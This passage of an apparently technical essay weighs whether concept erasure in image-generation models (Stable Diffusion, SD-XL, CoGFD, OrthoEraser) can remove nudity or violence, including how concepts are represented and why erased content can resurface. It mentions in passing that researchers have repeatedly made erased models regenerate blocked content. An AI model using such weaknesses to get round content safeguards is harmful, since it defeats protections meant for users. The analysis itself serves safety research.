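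Or nudity may be an absence, a person minus clothes. For linear edits, this is no better. Let "person" be $(1,0)$ and "clothed person" be $(1,1)$, so that the second entry stands for clothing and a nude person is $(1,-1)$. Since

$$(1,-1) = 2\,(1,0) - (1,1)$$

an edit that leaves "person" and "clothed person" alone leaves "nude person" alone too. But an absence has an obvious remedy, which is to teach the model to add clothes. The likely side effect is that swimmers, statues and figures in medical drawings acquire clothes as well.

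Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide some support for that remedy in *SELECT*. They compared five kinds of substitute on ten concepts and, like Bui and colleagues, found that a close relative of the target worked best. Their best substitute lacked the target's defining attribute, just as a clothed person lacks nudity. Violence has no such simple opposite, as the weak counterpart "with peace" showed.

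Finally, the model may have learned nudity as a whole, from many examples. Stable Diffusion 1.4 had adult material in its training data, and suppressing one autoencoder unit in its text encoder removed nearly all the nudity detected in images generated from I2P prompts. After OrthoEraser excluded the directions shared with harmless units, it still had a direction to subtract. The encoder therefore seems to give nudity its own direction, at least when the prompt names it, and the linear argument doesn't rule out erasing that direction.

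Even a combination that the model has learned as a single concept may be hard to erase if the concept is broad. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues measured how widely the effect of an edit spreads over cross-attention layers, using 100 celebrities, 100 styles and 100 objects. Celebrities depended on few layers, while styles and objects depended on more. The effect spread more widely for "dog" than for "corgi", and erasing "dog" depended more on the choice of substitute. The study didn't measure nudity, but nudity resembles "dog" in having many forms.

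One model can use all three routes. An edit may remove nudity as a learned whole but leave the model able to approximate it from parts. If the edited model still produces nudity, accurate anatomy would suggest that the learned whole survived, while a convincing torso with vague or wrong details would suggest assembly from parts. NudeNet's counts can't distinguish these cases because they don't measure whether the anatomy is accurate.

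Violence probably varies more from case to case. Blood has a distinctive look that a model can learn directly. A stabbing also depends on how the people and the knife are related, since the same two men and knife could appear in a cooking lesson. If the prompt contains a verb such as "stab", an edit can target that word, but if it describes only the people, the knife and the mood, the violence may exist only in their combination.

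### The case that it can work

Image generators are nonlinear, so their response to a combination of words can be more than the sum of their responses to each word. For example, a model can draw an animal for "bat" but a wooden club for "baseball bat." Blocking a combination also requires the model to distinguish a pair from its parts. CoGFD seems to have trained a model to do this by changing only cross-attention, and the objects and styles in the erased pairs remained recognizable more than 90 percent of the time outside those pairs.

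A developer that hosts its own model can also combine an edit with a gate and a check on the finished picture, and accept that some unwanted images will get through and some harmless requests will fail. The poor results on SD-XL come from methods that mostly targeted single concepts in an older model, so they may be weak evidence of what training designed for combinations could achieve on SD-XL.

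Nudity is a relatively favorable case because it is visible in the picture, existing classifiers detect it far better than they detect drunk driving, and clothing is a natural substitute.

### The case that it can't

CoGFD and the gates change only what the model does when someone asks for the combination. The model can still draw the parts, and it can still combine things in general, which newer models do much better. Researchers have repeatedly made erased models produce the content again. If erasure means that the model can no longer draw the combination, no experiment has achieved it while keeping the parts, and the argument about models that never saw the concept in training suggests that none will.

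The goal itself also has a problem, because the definition of $p'$ requires that every picture either shows the combination or doesn't. But a driver with an alcohol-free beer looks exactly like a driver with a beer, and an actor in stage blood can look exactly like a wounded man. A developer who wants to keep one and remove the other can't do so by changing which pictures the model makes, because the pictures are the same. This affects violence more than nudity, since a picture of a nude figure shows nudity regardless of context, while a man covered in red may be a murder victim or an actor.
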